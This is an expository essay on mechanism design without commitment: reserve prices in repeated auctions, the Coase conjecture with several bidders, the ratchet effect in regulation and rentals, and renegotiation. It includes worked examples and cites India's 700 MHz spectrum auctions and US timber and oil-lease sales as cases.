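Fewer people bid than with commitment, even though the reserve is below 1/2, because some bidders prefer to wait for a lower reserve. With commitment, everyone whose value is at least the reserve bids, so the reserve and the cutoff are the same number. Here the reserve is 0.467 and the cutoff is 0.667. A bidder with value 0.6 has an expected gain of 0.089 from bidding now and 0.100 from waiting for a reserve of 1/3, so he doesn't bid, and neither does anyone else with a value between 0.467 and 0.667.

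To get every bidder with a value above 1/2 to bid in the first auction, the seller would have to lower the first reserve to 0.35. The second reserve would then be 1/4, and her revenue would fall to 0.383. If she set a first reserve of 1/2, the cutoff would rise to 0.714 and she would earn 0.392, slightly less than the best she can do.

The good is also less likely to remain unsold forever, with a probability of 1/9 compared with 1/4 under full commitment. However, buyers who wait get it later.

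| δ | Cutoff | First reserve | Second reserve | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.466 | 0.263 | 0.405 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.278 | 0.398 | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.613 | 0.452 | 0.306 | 0.393 | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.507 | 0.382 | 0.397 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0 |

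As δ increases, the first reserve falls until δ is about 0.6 and then rises, staying below 1/2 until δ reaches 8/9. More patient bidders need a bigger discount to bid now, which lowers the reserve, but a more patient seller also sets a higher cutoff, which raises it. The discount has the larger effect while the reserve is falling, and the higher cutoff has the larger effect after that.

### Patience, competition and the number of auctions

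The loss disappears when δ is 0 or 1, for the same reasons as with a single buyer. It is greatest at δ = 16/21, or about 0.76, where it is 5.8 percent of the benchmark, compared with 11 percent in the worst case with one buyer.

The condition that determines the cutoff explains why competition helps. With n uniform bidders it is

(1 − δ)(2c − 1) = δ(1 − c)/2ⁿ.

The left side is the cost of delaying a sale to a bidder at the cutoff. The right side is the benefit of a higher reserve tomorrow, which excludes bidders at c/2. Each extra bidder halves this benefit, because it halves the likelihood that the highest value is near c/2 relative to the likelihood that it is near c. The cutoff therefore moves quickly towards 1/2. At δ = 0.8 it is 0.75 with one bidder, 0.667 with two, 0.6 with three and 0.501 with ten.

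The loss shrinks too, from 10 percent with one buyer to 5.8 percent with two bidders and 2.8 percent with three. With ten bidders, even an auction with no reserve price earns within about 0.01 percent of the benchmark, so the promise to withhold the good is worth almost nothing. Skreta concludes that auction design matters most when supply rises sharply relative to demand, and mentions the distressed property that came up for sale in the United States and Europe after the financial crisis.

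The seller loses more when she has more chances to sell. Skreta extends the result by induction to any finite number of periods, and gives formulas for the cutoffs with two uniform bidders and up to four periods. If δ stays at 0.8 between successive auctions, a seller with three periods sets reserves of about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.21. Her loss rises from 5.8 percent with two periods to 9.1 percent with three and 10.9 percent with four. McAfee and Vincent studied the case with no last period, where the loss approaches its upper limit of 20 percent as the time between auctions shrinks to zero.

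Skreta acknowledges that a fixed last period gives the seller some commitment, which goes somewhat against the spirit of the analysis. But Skreta points out that some sellers do face a deadline, such as financial institutions that must dispose of confiscated property within a certain time.

The size of δ depends on how long the seller waits before holding the second auction. For oil and gas tracts that the US government auctioned again, the 2007 draft of Skreta's paper gives an average wait of 2.7 years. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, δ is then about 0.88, and the loss with two uniform bidders and two periods is about 5 percent. A seller of wine or used cars who can hold another sale next month has a δ much closer to 1. Her loss in the two-period model would be very small, but she can usually hold further sales in later months, which that model does not allow.

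### Bidders with different value distributions

When the bidders' values come from different distributions, each bidder has his own cutoff. In the mechanism in Skreta's 2007 draft, each bidder either reports a value above his cutoff or waits. If several bidders report values, Myerson's rule determines which of them wins and at what price. If only one does, he pays a personal reserve price, which the seller sets so that he would be indifferent between buying and waiting if his value were exactly at his cutoff. If everyone waits, the seller holds Myerson's auction tomorrow, based on her new beliefs.

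In this case the second auction can sell to the wrong bidder as well as sell too often, judged by what the seller would have chosen in advance. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0,2]. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. With full commitment, the seller would set reserves of 1/2 and 1 and let the second bidder win only if his value exceeded the first bidder's by at least 1/2. In a second auction with cutoffs c₁ and c₂, the virtual values are 2v − c₁ and 2v − c₂, and the required margin is (c₂ − c₁)/2. If δ is small, the cutoffs are close to 1/2 and 1, so the margin is only about 1/4.

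This makes it harder to prove that pooling is best. With identical bidders and a common cutoff, the bidder with the higher value has the higher virtual value today and tomorrow, so only the reserve is distorted. Skreta can then show directly that pooling distorts it least. When bidders differ, a more complicated pattern of revelation could conceivably bring tomorrow's ranking closer to the ideal one. In the 2007 draft, Skreta called general conclusions from direct comparison "quite challenging, if not impossible", and relied on the principle that a seller who learns less has fewer ways to depart from her plan. The 2013 version uses the cancelling argument from above. If two actions lead to different auctions tomorrow, today's sales have to make up the difference. Merging the actions removes that distortion and one set of constraints on the seller. This argument is still less explicit than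 the proof for identical bidders, which compares the reserves directly.

### What the bidders learn about one another

With more than one bidder, the seller can decide what to tell each bidder after the first auction. She might publish every bid, say nothing, or give each bidder a private and partly random hint about his rivals. In the equilibrium above she has nothing to disclose, because she holds the second auction only if nobody bid in the first. But a claim that no mechanism does better must also cover schemes in which she collects information in period 1 and releases it selectively.

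Skreta (2008), in *On the Informed Seller Problem*, proved that with independent private values the seller's best revenue in the later auction is the same whatever she discloses. The paper on auctions applies this theorem to the seller in period 2. Without the theorem, there was reason to think that private hints might have raised her revenue. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that if the types of risk-neutral bidders are even slightly correlated, a seller can often extract the whole surplus. Private hints can create such correlation, since each bidder's beliefs about his rivals become part of what he privately knows.

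One reason is that the optimal second auction does not depend on what bidders believe. With identical bidders, it can be a second-price auction, where each bids his value whatever he believes about his rivals. The seller can therefore always earn as much as she would if everyone had seen everything.

The seller cannot earn more by charging for information about rivals. She and the bidders start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, so a bidder expects to lose from any side payment from which she expects to profit, and he refuses it. She also learns nothing new about a bidder's value from this information. Bidders with many different values can hold the same beliefs about their rivals, and a bidder can still imitate the same range of other values as before, so he keeps the same information rent.

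The theorem depends on the seller's freedom to choose the auction. Skreta cites a 2001 result by Landsberger and colleagues that in a first-price auction, a seller who knows how the bidders' values rank raises her revenue by announcing the ranking, because bidders decide how far below their values to bid based on what they expect from their rivals. The theorem also depends on private values. If one bidder's information affects what the good is worth to another, disclosure can change revenue, and Skreta finds that the seller then does best to reveal nothing before she chooses her auction.

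What the seller herself learns can also affect her revenue. In the 2007 draft, Skreta reports that a seller who observes only whether the good has been sold can earn strictly more than one who sees every action. Doval and Skreta found something similar for a single buyer whose reports the mechanism hides.

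## Unsold lots that return with no deadline

In Skreta's model, the seller knows which auction will be her last. Most sellers who offer unsold goods again have no such deadline. McAfee and Vincent mention Christie's wine auctions in Chicago, where regular bidders saw the same rare bottles in sale after sale. They also mention government sales of timber, oil tracts and property, where offering unsold lots again was official policy. When a tract of timber did not sell, the US Forest Service offered it again with a reserve price 10 percent lower.

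The US government also leases offshore tracts for oil and gas, and it rejects high bids that it considers too low. Porter (1995), in *The Role of Information in U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Auctions*, studied these sales from 1954 onwards and is Skreta's source for how often rejected tracts came up again. The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy followed 14 tracts in the Gulf of Mexico on which the government had rejected the high bid at Sale 259. At Sale 261, eight of them drew new bids, seven of which were higher than before. Even if the rejected bids on the other six are counted as losses, the government gained about $8.7 million overall. But on another tract, the government rejected high bids of $1.8 million at one sale and $583,000 at the next, and nobody bid at the third.

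These sales show that sellers do return to the market, but they are a poor test of the theory. Oil companies all estimate the value of the same deposit, and their estimates change between sales. In the models below, values are private and never change, so when a lot fails to sell, the seller learns only that her bidders value it less than she had hoped.

India's 700 MHz mobile spectrum is a recent example with public reserve prices. According to *Recommendations on The Auction of Radio Frequency Spectrum in the Frequency Bands* (2026), by the telecom regulator TRAI, the government first offered the band in 2016, in each of 22 service areas, and sold none of it. The reserve for the whole country came to about US$60 billion, which GSMA's *There are lessons to be learnt from India's 700 MHz auction* called unrealistic. In March 2021 the government cut the reserve by 43 percent, and again nobody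 bid. Firstpost reported that the regulator recommended cutting reserves by nearly 39 percent across all bands before the 2022 auction. In that auction, 10 MHz of the 700 MHz band sold in every area.

Bidders had good reason to expect the band to return. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, thought a new auction likely after the first failure, and the International Institute of Communications' *India raises record revenue as 700 MHz spectrum goes unsold* (2021) reported the same expectation after the second. The government had told the regulator that idle spectrum "is a waste for the economy", according to TRAI's *Recommendations on Auction of Spectrum in frequency bands identified for IMT/5G* (2022). By 2026 bidders could also predict the discount. India TV (2026) describes it as established practice to set the reserve for an unsold band at 60 percent of the last price discovered.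 Still, nobody can say how many operators were waiting for a cut in 2016 and 2021 and how many found the price too high.

### A reserve that falls in every round

Suppose n bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and the good is worth nothing to the seller. Each period she announces a reserve price and holds a second-price auction, until the good sells. McAfee and Vincent solve for a stationary equilibrium. If v is the highest value a bidder may still have, bidders with values above γv bid and the others wait. When nobody bids, the seller knows all values are below γv. These values are still uniformly distributed, so she faces the same problem at a smaller scale, and γ is the same in every round.

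As in the two-period auction, today's reserve has to leave a bidder at the cutoff c indifferent between bidding and waiting. With uniform values it is ρc, where

ρ = 1 − δ(1 − γⁿ)/(n(1 − δγⁿ)).

Virtual values give the seller's best γ. In the first round, a bidder with value x has a virtual value of 2x − 1, and the cutoffs over time are γ, γ², γ³ and so on. If the seller raises the first cutoff by 1 percent, all the later ones rise by 1 percent too, and bidders at each cutoff buy one round later than they would have. The delay costs her money where the virtual value is positive and saves her money where it is negative. At the best γ these effects cancel:

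(2γ − 1) + δγⁿ(2γ² − 1) + δ²γ^(2n)(2γ³ − 1) + … = 0.

Each term carries an extra factor of δγⁿ because later cutoffs matter less. The money arrives a period later, a 1 percent change in a lower cutoff affects a narrower range of values, and the highest of n values is less likely to be that low. The series adds up to McAfee and Vincent's condition,

2γ − 1 = δγ^(n+1).

With two bidders and δ = 0.9, γ is about 0.595 and ρ about 0.573. The first reserve is therefore 0.341, and only bidders with values above 0.595 bid. Each time nobody bids, the reserve drops by about 40 percent, first to 0.203 and then to 0.121. The good sells in the first auction with probability 65 percent and within three auctions with probability 96 percent. Expected revenue is 0.351, slightly above the 1/3 that the seller could earn with no reserve but below the 0.397 she earned with the same δ and a deadline after two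 periods.

| δ (two bidders) | γ | First reserve | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.539 | 0.427 | 0.390 |
| 0.9 | 0.595 | 0.341 | 0.351 |
| 0.99 | 0.615 | 0.313 | 0.335 |
| approaching 1 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.333 |

As δ approaches 1, revenue falls to that of an auction without a reserve, which is the Coase conjecture's analogue for several buyers. The first reserve does not fall to zero, unlike the opening price with a single buyer, because a bidder who waits for a lower reserve still has to outbid his rival. If his value is at the cutoff c and his rival's is below it, he expects to pay about c/2 in later auctions, so he is willing to pay that much now.

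Unlike under full commitment, the reserve also depends on the number of bidders. At δ = 0.9, the first reserve rises from 0.341 with two bidders to 0.417 with five, because a bidder with more rivals has less to gain from waiting.

McAfee and Vincent prove similar results for other distributions when buyers' lowest possible value is above the seller's. The equilibrium path of reserve prices is then essentially unique, and a sequence of first-price auctions has an equilibrium with the same reserve prices and revenue.

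### What a year's delay is worth

A seller who can keep an unsold good off the market for a fixed time has some commitment power, and McAfee and Vincent estimate how much. They take an interest rate of 5 percent a year and measure the seller's gain from using reserves as a share of what she would gain from them under full commitment. If she can hold the good back for a year each time, the share is at most 10 percent with two bidders and 4 percent with five. If she can hold it back for only six months, it is 5 percent and 3 percent. (Putting δ = 1/1.05 into the formulas above gives slightly more for the one-year delay, about 11 and 5 percent.)

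With two bidders, even the one-year delay adds less than 3 percent to the revenue from an auction with no reserve. McAfee and Vincent see this as support for Bulow and Klemperer's advice that a seller should look for more bidders before worrying about the reserve. In the uniform example, a third bidder raises revenue without any reserve from 1/3 to 1/2, more than the seller would earn from two bidders under full commitment.

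The Forest Service's rule does not fit the model well. A reserve that falls by 10 percent a round requires γ = 0.9, but with two or more bidders γ never exceeds 0.618, so the reserve should fall by at least 38 percent a round. India's 43 percent cut would meet this condition. Assuming that the Forest Service held a new auction every six months and that real interest rates were between 3 and 10 percent, McAfee and Vincent find that its rule would be optimal only if there were essentially one bidder, and there were plainly more.

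They suggest that the Forest Service may have been worried about collusion, since bidders who collude act as one buyer. Two colluding bidders with uniform values act like a single buyer whose value is the higher of the two. For that buyer the seller's condition becomes 3γ² − 2δγ³ = 1, and with an interest rate of 5 percent and half-yearly auctions, the reserve should fall by about 11 percent a round. The rule is therefore a sensible response to a bidding ring, but this isn't evidence that a ring existed or that the Forest Service reasoned this way.

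### Two bidders, three bidders

With one buyer whose lowest possible value is zero, reputational equilibria let the seller keep to a slowly falling price. McAfee and Vincent doubted that such equilibria would exist with several bidders. Liu and colleagues showed exactly when they exist in the limit as the time between auctions shrinks to zero.

Their uniform example begins with an opening auction, after which the reserve falls continuously at a rate a. The cutoff falls at the same rate. Write r for the interest rate and k for r/a, so that a larger k means a slower fall and k = 0 means that the reserve drops to zero at once, which amounts to an efficient auction. A bidder at the cutoff v who waits a moment longer will face a lower reserve, but he loses a little to discounting and runs the risk that a rival buys first. He is indifferent if the reserve is

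v × (n − 1 + k)/(n + k).

The seller therefore receives this fraction of the buyer's value whenever the good sells. The discounted value of the eventual sale averages vn/(n + 1 + k), which is smaller if the reserve falls slowly. At any moment she could instead drop the reserve to zero and earn v(n − 1)/(n + 1). She keeps to the schedule only if

(n − 1 + k)/(n + k) × n/(n + 1 + k) ≥ (n − 1)/(n + 1).

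For two or more bidders and a positive k, this simplifies to

k ≤ (1 + 2n − n²)/(n − 1).

The right side is positive only if n is below 1 + √2, or about 2.41. With three bidders, no schedule of this kind is believable, because the seller would always rather hold an efficient auction immediately. With two bidders, the slowest she can credibly lower the reserve is at the interest rate.

The difference comes from how much of the surplus competition already gives the seller. In an efficient auction she receives half of the winner's value on average with two bidders and two thirds with three. Slowing the reserve's fall slightly raises her share but delays the sale, and she bears her share of the cost of delay. For small k, with two bidders, she gains about vk/6 from the higher share and loses about vk/9 from the delay. With three bidders she gains only vk/12 and loses vk/8.

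With two bidders, the best schedule opens with a reserve of 4/9, and bidders with values above 2/3 bid immediately. The reserve then falls at the rate of interest. Expected revenue is 31/81, or about 0.383, which recovers 59 percent of the difference between 1/3 and the commitment benchmark of 5/12. If the reserve fell twice as fast, the seller could earn at most 0.366. She does best with the slowest schedule she can sustain because it delays sales to low-value bidders, whose virtual values are negative, and lets her sell to more of the high-value bidders at the start. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the reserve takes about 14 years to halve.

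The seller cannot count on earning 0.383, since any revenue between 1/3 and 31/81 is possible in some equilibrium. She earns 0.383 only if bidders expect her to follow the slow schedule and expect a collapse if she leaves it. Liu and colleagues suggest that she might create these expectations by announcing her planned reserves, even though the announcement does not bind her.

### Why the threat is weaker with competition

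A seller with one buyer keeps to her schedule because abandoning it would leave her with almost nothing, but a seller with several bidders can always set a reserve of zero. Everyone then bids his true value and the good sells, whatever the bidders expected of her before. So no punishment for abandoning her schedule can push her revenue below that of an efficient auction.

This rules out the full-commitment solution, because if nobody bids at the reserve of 1/2, an auction without a reserve would then bring in 1/6 on average, while keeping the reserve at 1/2 would bring in nothing.

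Liu and colleagues turn the same observation into a general method. They find the plan that would earn the most for a seller with full commitment, provided that continuing it is always worth at least as much to her as holding an efficient auction immediately. Every equilibrium must meet this condition, so the solution is an upper limit on what she can earn without commitment. They then construct equilibria with revenue arbitrarily close to that limit. If the seller deviates, play switches to the stationary equilibria studied in *Coasian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions* (Liu, Mierendorff and Shi, 2023), where revenue approaches that of an efficient auction as auctions become more frequent.

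Under mild conditions, the seller can do no better than an efficient auction when there are three or more bidders and the density of values is bounded near the lowest value. With two bidders, a falling reserve price earns more than an efficient auction if the density at the lowest value is positive, but not if it is zero. Only the bottom of the distribution matters for this comparison, because after enough time without a bid, only the lowest values are left. If the seller would certainly hold an efficient auction at that stage, she would gain nothing then from having been patient, so she would abandon the slow schedule near its end, and therefore at every earlier stage too.

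Suppose the probability that a bidder's value is below v is v^m. The falling reserve helps if the number of bidders is below 1 + √(m + 1)/m. At m = 1, the uniform case, this limit is 2.41. At m = 2 it is 1.87, so a falling reserve doesn't help even with two bidders. Values are concentrated near the top of whatever range remains, and competition alone brings a good price. At m = 1/2 the density is unbounded near zero and very low values are common. The limit is 3.45, so a falling reserve helps with three bidders as well.

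### When the seller does not know how many bidders she has

The results so far apply when every bidder is willing to pay at least what the good is worth to the seller. If some bidders may value it less than she does, she does not know how many serious bidders she faces. Liu and colleagues find that slowly falling reserve prices can then beat an immediate efficient auction for any number of potential bidders.

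Suppose each of three potential bidders has a 10 percent chance of not wanting the good and is otherwise serious, with a value uniform on [0,1]. At the start, at least two are serious with probability 97 percent. If nobody has bid by the time the cutoff falls to 0.01, each bidder is serious with probability of only about 8 percent. There is then a 21 percent chance that exactly one is serious and a 2 percent chance that two or more are. An auction with no reserve earns money only if at least two serious bidders compete, so the seller would now earn almost nothing by abandoning the schedule, as with a single buyer. The threat of that outcome can again keep the seller on schedule, and bidders can believe that the reserve will fall slowly.

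If there are three or more bidders and the density is bounded, the seller's best revenue approaches that of an efficient auction as the chance that a bidder isn't serious goes to zero.

India's 700 MHz band looks more like this case than like an auction with three known competitors. Business Standard counts three companies in the 2021 auction and four in 2022, but the government offered more of the band than they wanted. The Department of Telecommunications' *Auction 2022 Aggregate Data by Area Band* lists demand for two of the five blocks in Andhra Pradesh, at 1,590 crore rupees (15.9 billion) each. Reliance Jio now holds all the 700 MHz spectrum sold in 2022, according to TRAI. Competition could not push the price up, so the government depended on its reserve price much as a seller with one buyer does. The advice to drop the reserve with three bidders assumes that they all want the same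 object.

### Contracts and further lots

Liu and colleagues doubt that a seller could bind herself by signing a contract never to sell the good below a certain price, even if a court can make her honor the rules of today's auction. A seller who breaks the rules of an auction in progress harms the winning bidder, who will go to court. But once an auction has failed, the seller and the bidders would all gain from renegotiating a contract that keeps the good off the market. They would therefore renegotiate it, and bidders would expect this from the beginning.

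When a seller auctions several identical items one after another, losing bidders return for the next auction, so what they reveal in one can count against them later. *Optimal Reserve Prices in Sequential Auctions with Imperfect Commitment* analyses this form of the commitment problem. If the seller uses Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, she sees only the winning bid. An equilibrium then exists in which bidders with higher values bid more, but some bidders sit out the early rounds even though their values exceed the asking price, and those who take part bid much less than they otherwise would. Hiding even more from the seller increases the loss, whereas in the two-period sale of a single good, a seller who observed less could earn more. If the seller uses sealed bids and sees all of them, no equilibrium exists in which bids rise with values, however slight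 her lack of commitment.

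## A supplier or customer who is dealt with again

Losing bidders in a sequence of auctions hold back because they will meet the seller again. A single customer who rents equipment every year, a firm that regularly wins public contracts and an advertiser who bids in online auctions every day have the same reason to hold back. If they accept good terms today, they show that they could have accepted worse ones, and tomorrow's terms will be harsher. This caution is called the ratchet effect. Early work on it dealt with centrally planned economies. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) started from the observation that planners revised a firm's incentive scheme based on its past performance, so a factory that did well could expect a more demanding plan.

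### Renting to the same customer twice

Suppose a customer can rent a machine in each of two periods. He values each period's use at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 1 otherwise, and his value is the same in both periods. The machine costs its owner nothing. With full commitment, she charges 2 in both periods and earns 1.2(1 + δ) in expectation.

Now suppose she can commit only to the current period's price. If a high-value customer accepts an offer that a low-value customer would refuse, she will charge him 2 tomorrow and he will gain nothing then. If he refuses, she takes him for a low-value customer and charges 1 tomorrow, which gives him a gain worth δ today. To get him to accept today, she has to leave him δ, so she charges 2 − δ. Her revenue is

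0.6(2 − δ) + δ(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.2 + δ,

which is 0.2δ less than with commitment.

She could instead charge 1 today. Both types accept, she learns nothing, and tomorrow she charges 2. She earns 1 + 1.2δ, which is less than 1.2 + δ if δ is below 1.

If the second period is longer than the first, δ can exceed 1. A month's trial followed by a year's rental, for example, has a δ of about 12. The separating price of 2 − δ is then below 1, and the plan fails because the low-value customer accepts it as well as the high-value one. At δ = 1.5 the price is 0.5, so the low-value customer gains 0.5 in the first period and refuses to pay 2 in the second. Economists call this "take the money and run". At δ = 3 the owner would have to pay the customer 1 to take the machine, and a low-value customer would take the payment and leave.

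If both types accept, acceptance reveals nothing, so she may as well charge 1, the most that both will pay.

| δ | Commitment | Separating | Pooling | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 3.6 | impossible | 3.4 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 7.2 | impossible | 7.0 | 2.8% |

The loss is small when δ is high because pooling costs the owner only 0.2, however long the second period lasts. But under pooling she learns nothing about the customer until the last period.

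Lotteries and fees would not make separation possible either. The owner can tell customers apart only by how much more using the machine today is worth to a high-value customer than to a low-value one, which is at most 1. For separation to work, this difference has to outweigh the δ that a high-value customer gains tomorrow by passing for a low-value one.

The customer's freedom to leave also matters. If accepting today meant he had to rent tomorrow at whatever price she then set, a low-value customer who took the 0.5 at δ = 1.5 would lose 1.5 later. Baron and Besanko studied a regulated firm that must stay, under a regulator who must treat it fairly, and found that separation was possible.

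### More types make separation harder

With more than two possible values, the condition becomes stricter. Take two neighboring values, v and a slightly higher v + d, and suppose that the owner could tell all types apart after today. The customer with value v + d could imitate his neighbor and save d on tomorrow's price, so today's terms have to make up for a gain of δd. The neighbor could take the terms meant for v + d and leave. Both temptations disappear only if

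(x′ − x)d ≥ δd,

where x and x′ are the probabilities that the lower and the higher type get the machine today. The difference d cancels, so x′ has to exceed x by at least δ, no matter how similar the two types are.

Since a probability cannot rise by more than 1 in total, n types can separate completely only if (n − 1)δ is at most 1. The largest δ that meets this condition is 1 for two types, 1/2 for three, and 0.1 for eleven. With a continuum of types, full separation is impossible for any positive δ.

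### A regulated firm that chooses its effort

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved this kind of result for a firm that works for a regulator. In each of two periods, the firm carries out a project at a cost of β − e. Only the firm knows its inefficiency β, which is the same in both periods. Effort e lowers the cost but is unpleasant for the manager. The regulator sees the final cost, reimburses it and pays a transfer on top. She cannot tell whether a low cost reflects efficiency or effort. Every unit she pays costs society more than one unit, because taxes distort the economy, so she wants to pay the firm no more than necessary.

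Suppose effort costs the manager e²/2. If the regulator knew β, she would ask for an effort of 1, the level at which a little more effort would cost the manager as much as it saves, and she would pay a transfer of 0.5. A firm with β = 2.5 would then produce at a cost of 1.5. But a firm with β = 2 could also produce at 1.5, with an effort of only 0.5, and keep a rent of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

The regulator reduces this rent by asking the inefficient firm for less effort. Suppose the firm is efficient with probability 3/4 and each unit of public money costs society 1.25. In a one-period contract, the regulator then does best to ask the inefficient firm for an effort of 0.7, which lowers the efficient firm's rent to 0.225. The efficient firm still exerts an effort of 1. This distortion works like Myerson's reserve price, since the regulator gives up some gains from dealing with the inefficient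 firm so that she can pay the efficient one less.

Over two periods with short-term contracts, the efficient firm also considers its rent in period 2. If it reveals its type by producing at low cost in period 1, that rent is zero. If it passes for inefficient, the regulator will ask it for the effort suited to β = 2.5, and it will earn a rent of 0.375. The regulator must therefore pay it an extra 0.375δ in period 1 to reveal itself. Once δ exceeds about 1.07, the inefficient firm wants to take this payment too. It would work very hard for one period to produce at a cost of 1, and then quit.

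With two types, she can still separate them by setting their first-period costs further apart. The 1988 theorem applies to a continuum of types, where no first-period incentive scheme leads to an equilibrium in which every type reveals itself.

The proof in Laffont and Tirole's 1985 working paper compares a firm with its neighbors in efficiency. If a firm produces at the cost meant for a slightly less efficient one, it has only a second-order loss today, because it was already choosing the best cost for itself. It has a first-order gain tomorrow, because the regulator believes it is less efficient by some small amount d, which saves the firm d in effort. To prevent this, the regulator has to make transfers rise steeply as costs fall, but then each firm prefers to take the contract of its slightly more efficient neighbor and exit afterward.

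In the quadratic example, adding the two conditions shows that the first-period costs of two types that differ by d must be at least δ(1 − d/2) apart. This required gap grows toward δ as the types become more alike. With eleven types evenly spaced from 2 to 2.5 and δ = 0.9, first-period costs would have to span almost 9 units, although with full information they would range only from 1 to 1.5. Laffont and Tirole accordingly found that with a large finite number of types, separation requires absurdly high or low costs, which no regulator would want.

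Freixas and colleagues had already analyzed a planner without commitment, in a model with two types, linear incentive schemes and no choice of effort. Laffont and Tirole credited this work and pointed out that pooling is much less prominent when there are only two types.

When the regulator is only slightly uncertain about β, either nearly all types produce at the same cost, or types that are far apart produce at the same cost in a pattern with infinitely many switches between cost levels. Laffont and Tirole could not prove that a single cost target is best, but they argued that a regulator would prefer one because the complicated alternatives require her to know the exact distribution of types.

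In the example with quadratic effort costs and a uniform distribution, a single target leads to the same average marginal cost of effort as full commitment, so it does not reduce effort overall. But efficient firms can meet the target with little effort, while the least efficient ones have to work harder than they would if the regulator knew their type. Under full commitment, the more efficient firms work harder.

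Full separation also fails when the parties rely on informal promises, which they keep only because they value the relationship. *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information* (Malcomson, 2016) shows this for a continuum of fixed types, provided that once the type is known, neither party could be made better off without making the other worse off.

The ratchet effect depends on types that persist. If β were drawn independently each period, last year's cost would not help predict this year's. In the intermediate case, where a customer's values change but remain positively correlated, *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that whether a seller profits from varying her prices over time can depend on her ability to commit.

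### Contracts that both sides can reopen

With full commitment, the regulator offers the best one-period contract twice, for the same reason that a seller with a new unit every period cannot do better than repeating the best one-shot mechanism. The efficient firm earns 0.225 in each period. The regulator learns the firm's type in period 1 but does not use it in period 2.

Laffont and Tirole defended the assumption of short-term contracts by noting that one administration cannot bind the next. Other parties can sign a long-term contract that a court will enforce, but they can still replace it if both agree. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, solved this intermediate case and compared it with full commitment and short-term contracts.

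A long-term contract protects a firm that reveals its efficiency, because the regulator cannot withdraw a promised rent without the firm's consent. The regulator can also make part of the rent payable only if the firm delivers at low cost in period 2, so an inefficient firm can no longer collect the whole payment and then leave.

The remaining problem is the inefficient firm's contract. If the firm produces at a high cost in period 1, everyone knows its type, and the agreed effort of 0.7 in period 2 no longer serves a purpose. Raising it to 1 would save 0.3 in production costs and cost the manager 0.255, so both sides would agree to the change. The efficient firm foresees this and expects to earn 0.225 + 0.375δ by imitating the inefficient firm, instead of 0.225(1 + δ), so the regulator has to match the higher amount. The contract fails because the parties become too generous to the inefficient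 firm. With short-term contracts, the efficient firm also has to fear that the regulator will take away its rent.

The regulator can limit the damage by learning less in period 1. If some efficient firms also produce at the high cost in that period, a high cost no longer proves that a firm is inefficient, so the regulator still has a reason to keep period 2 effort below 1.

Contract length matters less than one might expect. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, proved that a series of renegotiable short-term contracts can do as well as the best long-term contract if nobody has relevant private information when the contracts are signed and certain other conditions hold. With private information, as here, Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, found that such a series can still match a long-term contract that the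 parties would not want to renegotiate, but it cannot replace one that they are unable to reopen.

### Renting or selling

The owner of the machine could also sell it outright. If she can commit, renting and selling bring her the same revenue. If she cannot, she faces the ratchet effect when she rents, and when she sells she faces Coase's problem, the temptation to cut the price for those who have not yet bought. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) compares renting with selling.

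In the earlier example, the customer values each period's use at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 1 otherwise. With two periods and δ below 1, selling earns 1.2 + δ, the same as renting. The two earn different amounts over a longer horizon. With ten periods and a δ of 0.9, charging 1 every period would earn 6.51.

If she sells, she can ask 7.51 for the machine at the start. A high-value customer accepts, because by waiting he could at best buy it one period later for 6.13. A low-value customer waits and pays 6.13. Her revenue is 6.71, which is 0.2 more than if she had charged 1 in every period.

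If she rents, a high-value customer who revealed himself at the start would pay 2 in each of the nine periods that follow. Any first price low enough to compensate him would also attract the low-value customer. This problem persists until the last two periods, so she charges 1 for eight periods and then 1.1 in the ninth to separate the types. She again earns 0.2 more than by charging 1 throughout, but because the gain comes in the ninth period, its present value at the start is only 0.09. Her total revenue is 6.60.

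With commitment she would gain the extra 0.2 in every period and earn 7.82. Liang's lecture notes on *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* give the same order for Hart and Tirole's general two-type model. Commitment earns the most, followed by selling and then renting.

A renegotiable long-term rental contract brings the seller's revenue back up to what she would earn by selling. It guarantees the customer the machine at a fixed price for all remaining periods, so it is in effect a sale. The seller can no longer exploit a customer who has signed, but renegotiation doesn't prevent her from offering better terms to one who hasn't.

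| Ten periods, δ = 0.9 | Full commitment | One period at a time | Renegotiable long-term contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 7.82 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| Renting to a known customer | 7.82 | 6.60 | 6.71 |
| Renting to anonymous customers | 7.82 | 7.82 | |

In the bottom row, the owner rents to a crowd of anonymous customers, 60 percent of whom have the high value. The same crowd returns every period, but she cannot connect today's rental with yesterday's, so nobody has a reason to hide a high value and she charges 2 every time. Renting is therefore the best arrangement without commitment if customers are anonymous and the worst if she knows who they are. Anonymity does not help her if she sells, because the customers who have not bought are still the ones with low values.

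### Why honest reports stop working

The rental example shows how the revelation principle, which Myerson's proof relied on, fails without commitment. At δ = 2, the owner's best plan is to charge 1 today and 2 tomorrow, which earns 3.4. Suppose she instead asks the customer his value, promises him the machine for 1 today whatever he says, and intends to charge 2 tomorrow. If a low-value customer answers honestly, she will want to charge him 1 tomorrow, because otherwise he won't rent. A high-value customer will therefore claim a low value. She cannot get the outcome she wanted by asking, because she is unable to ignore an honest answer.

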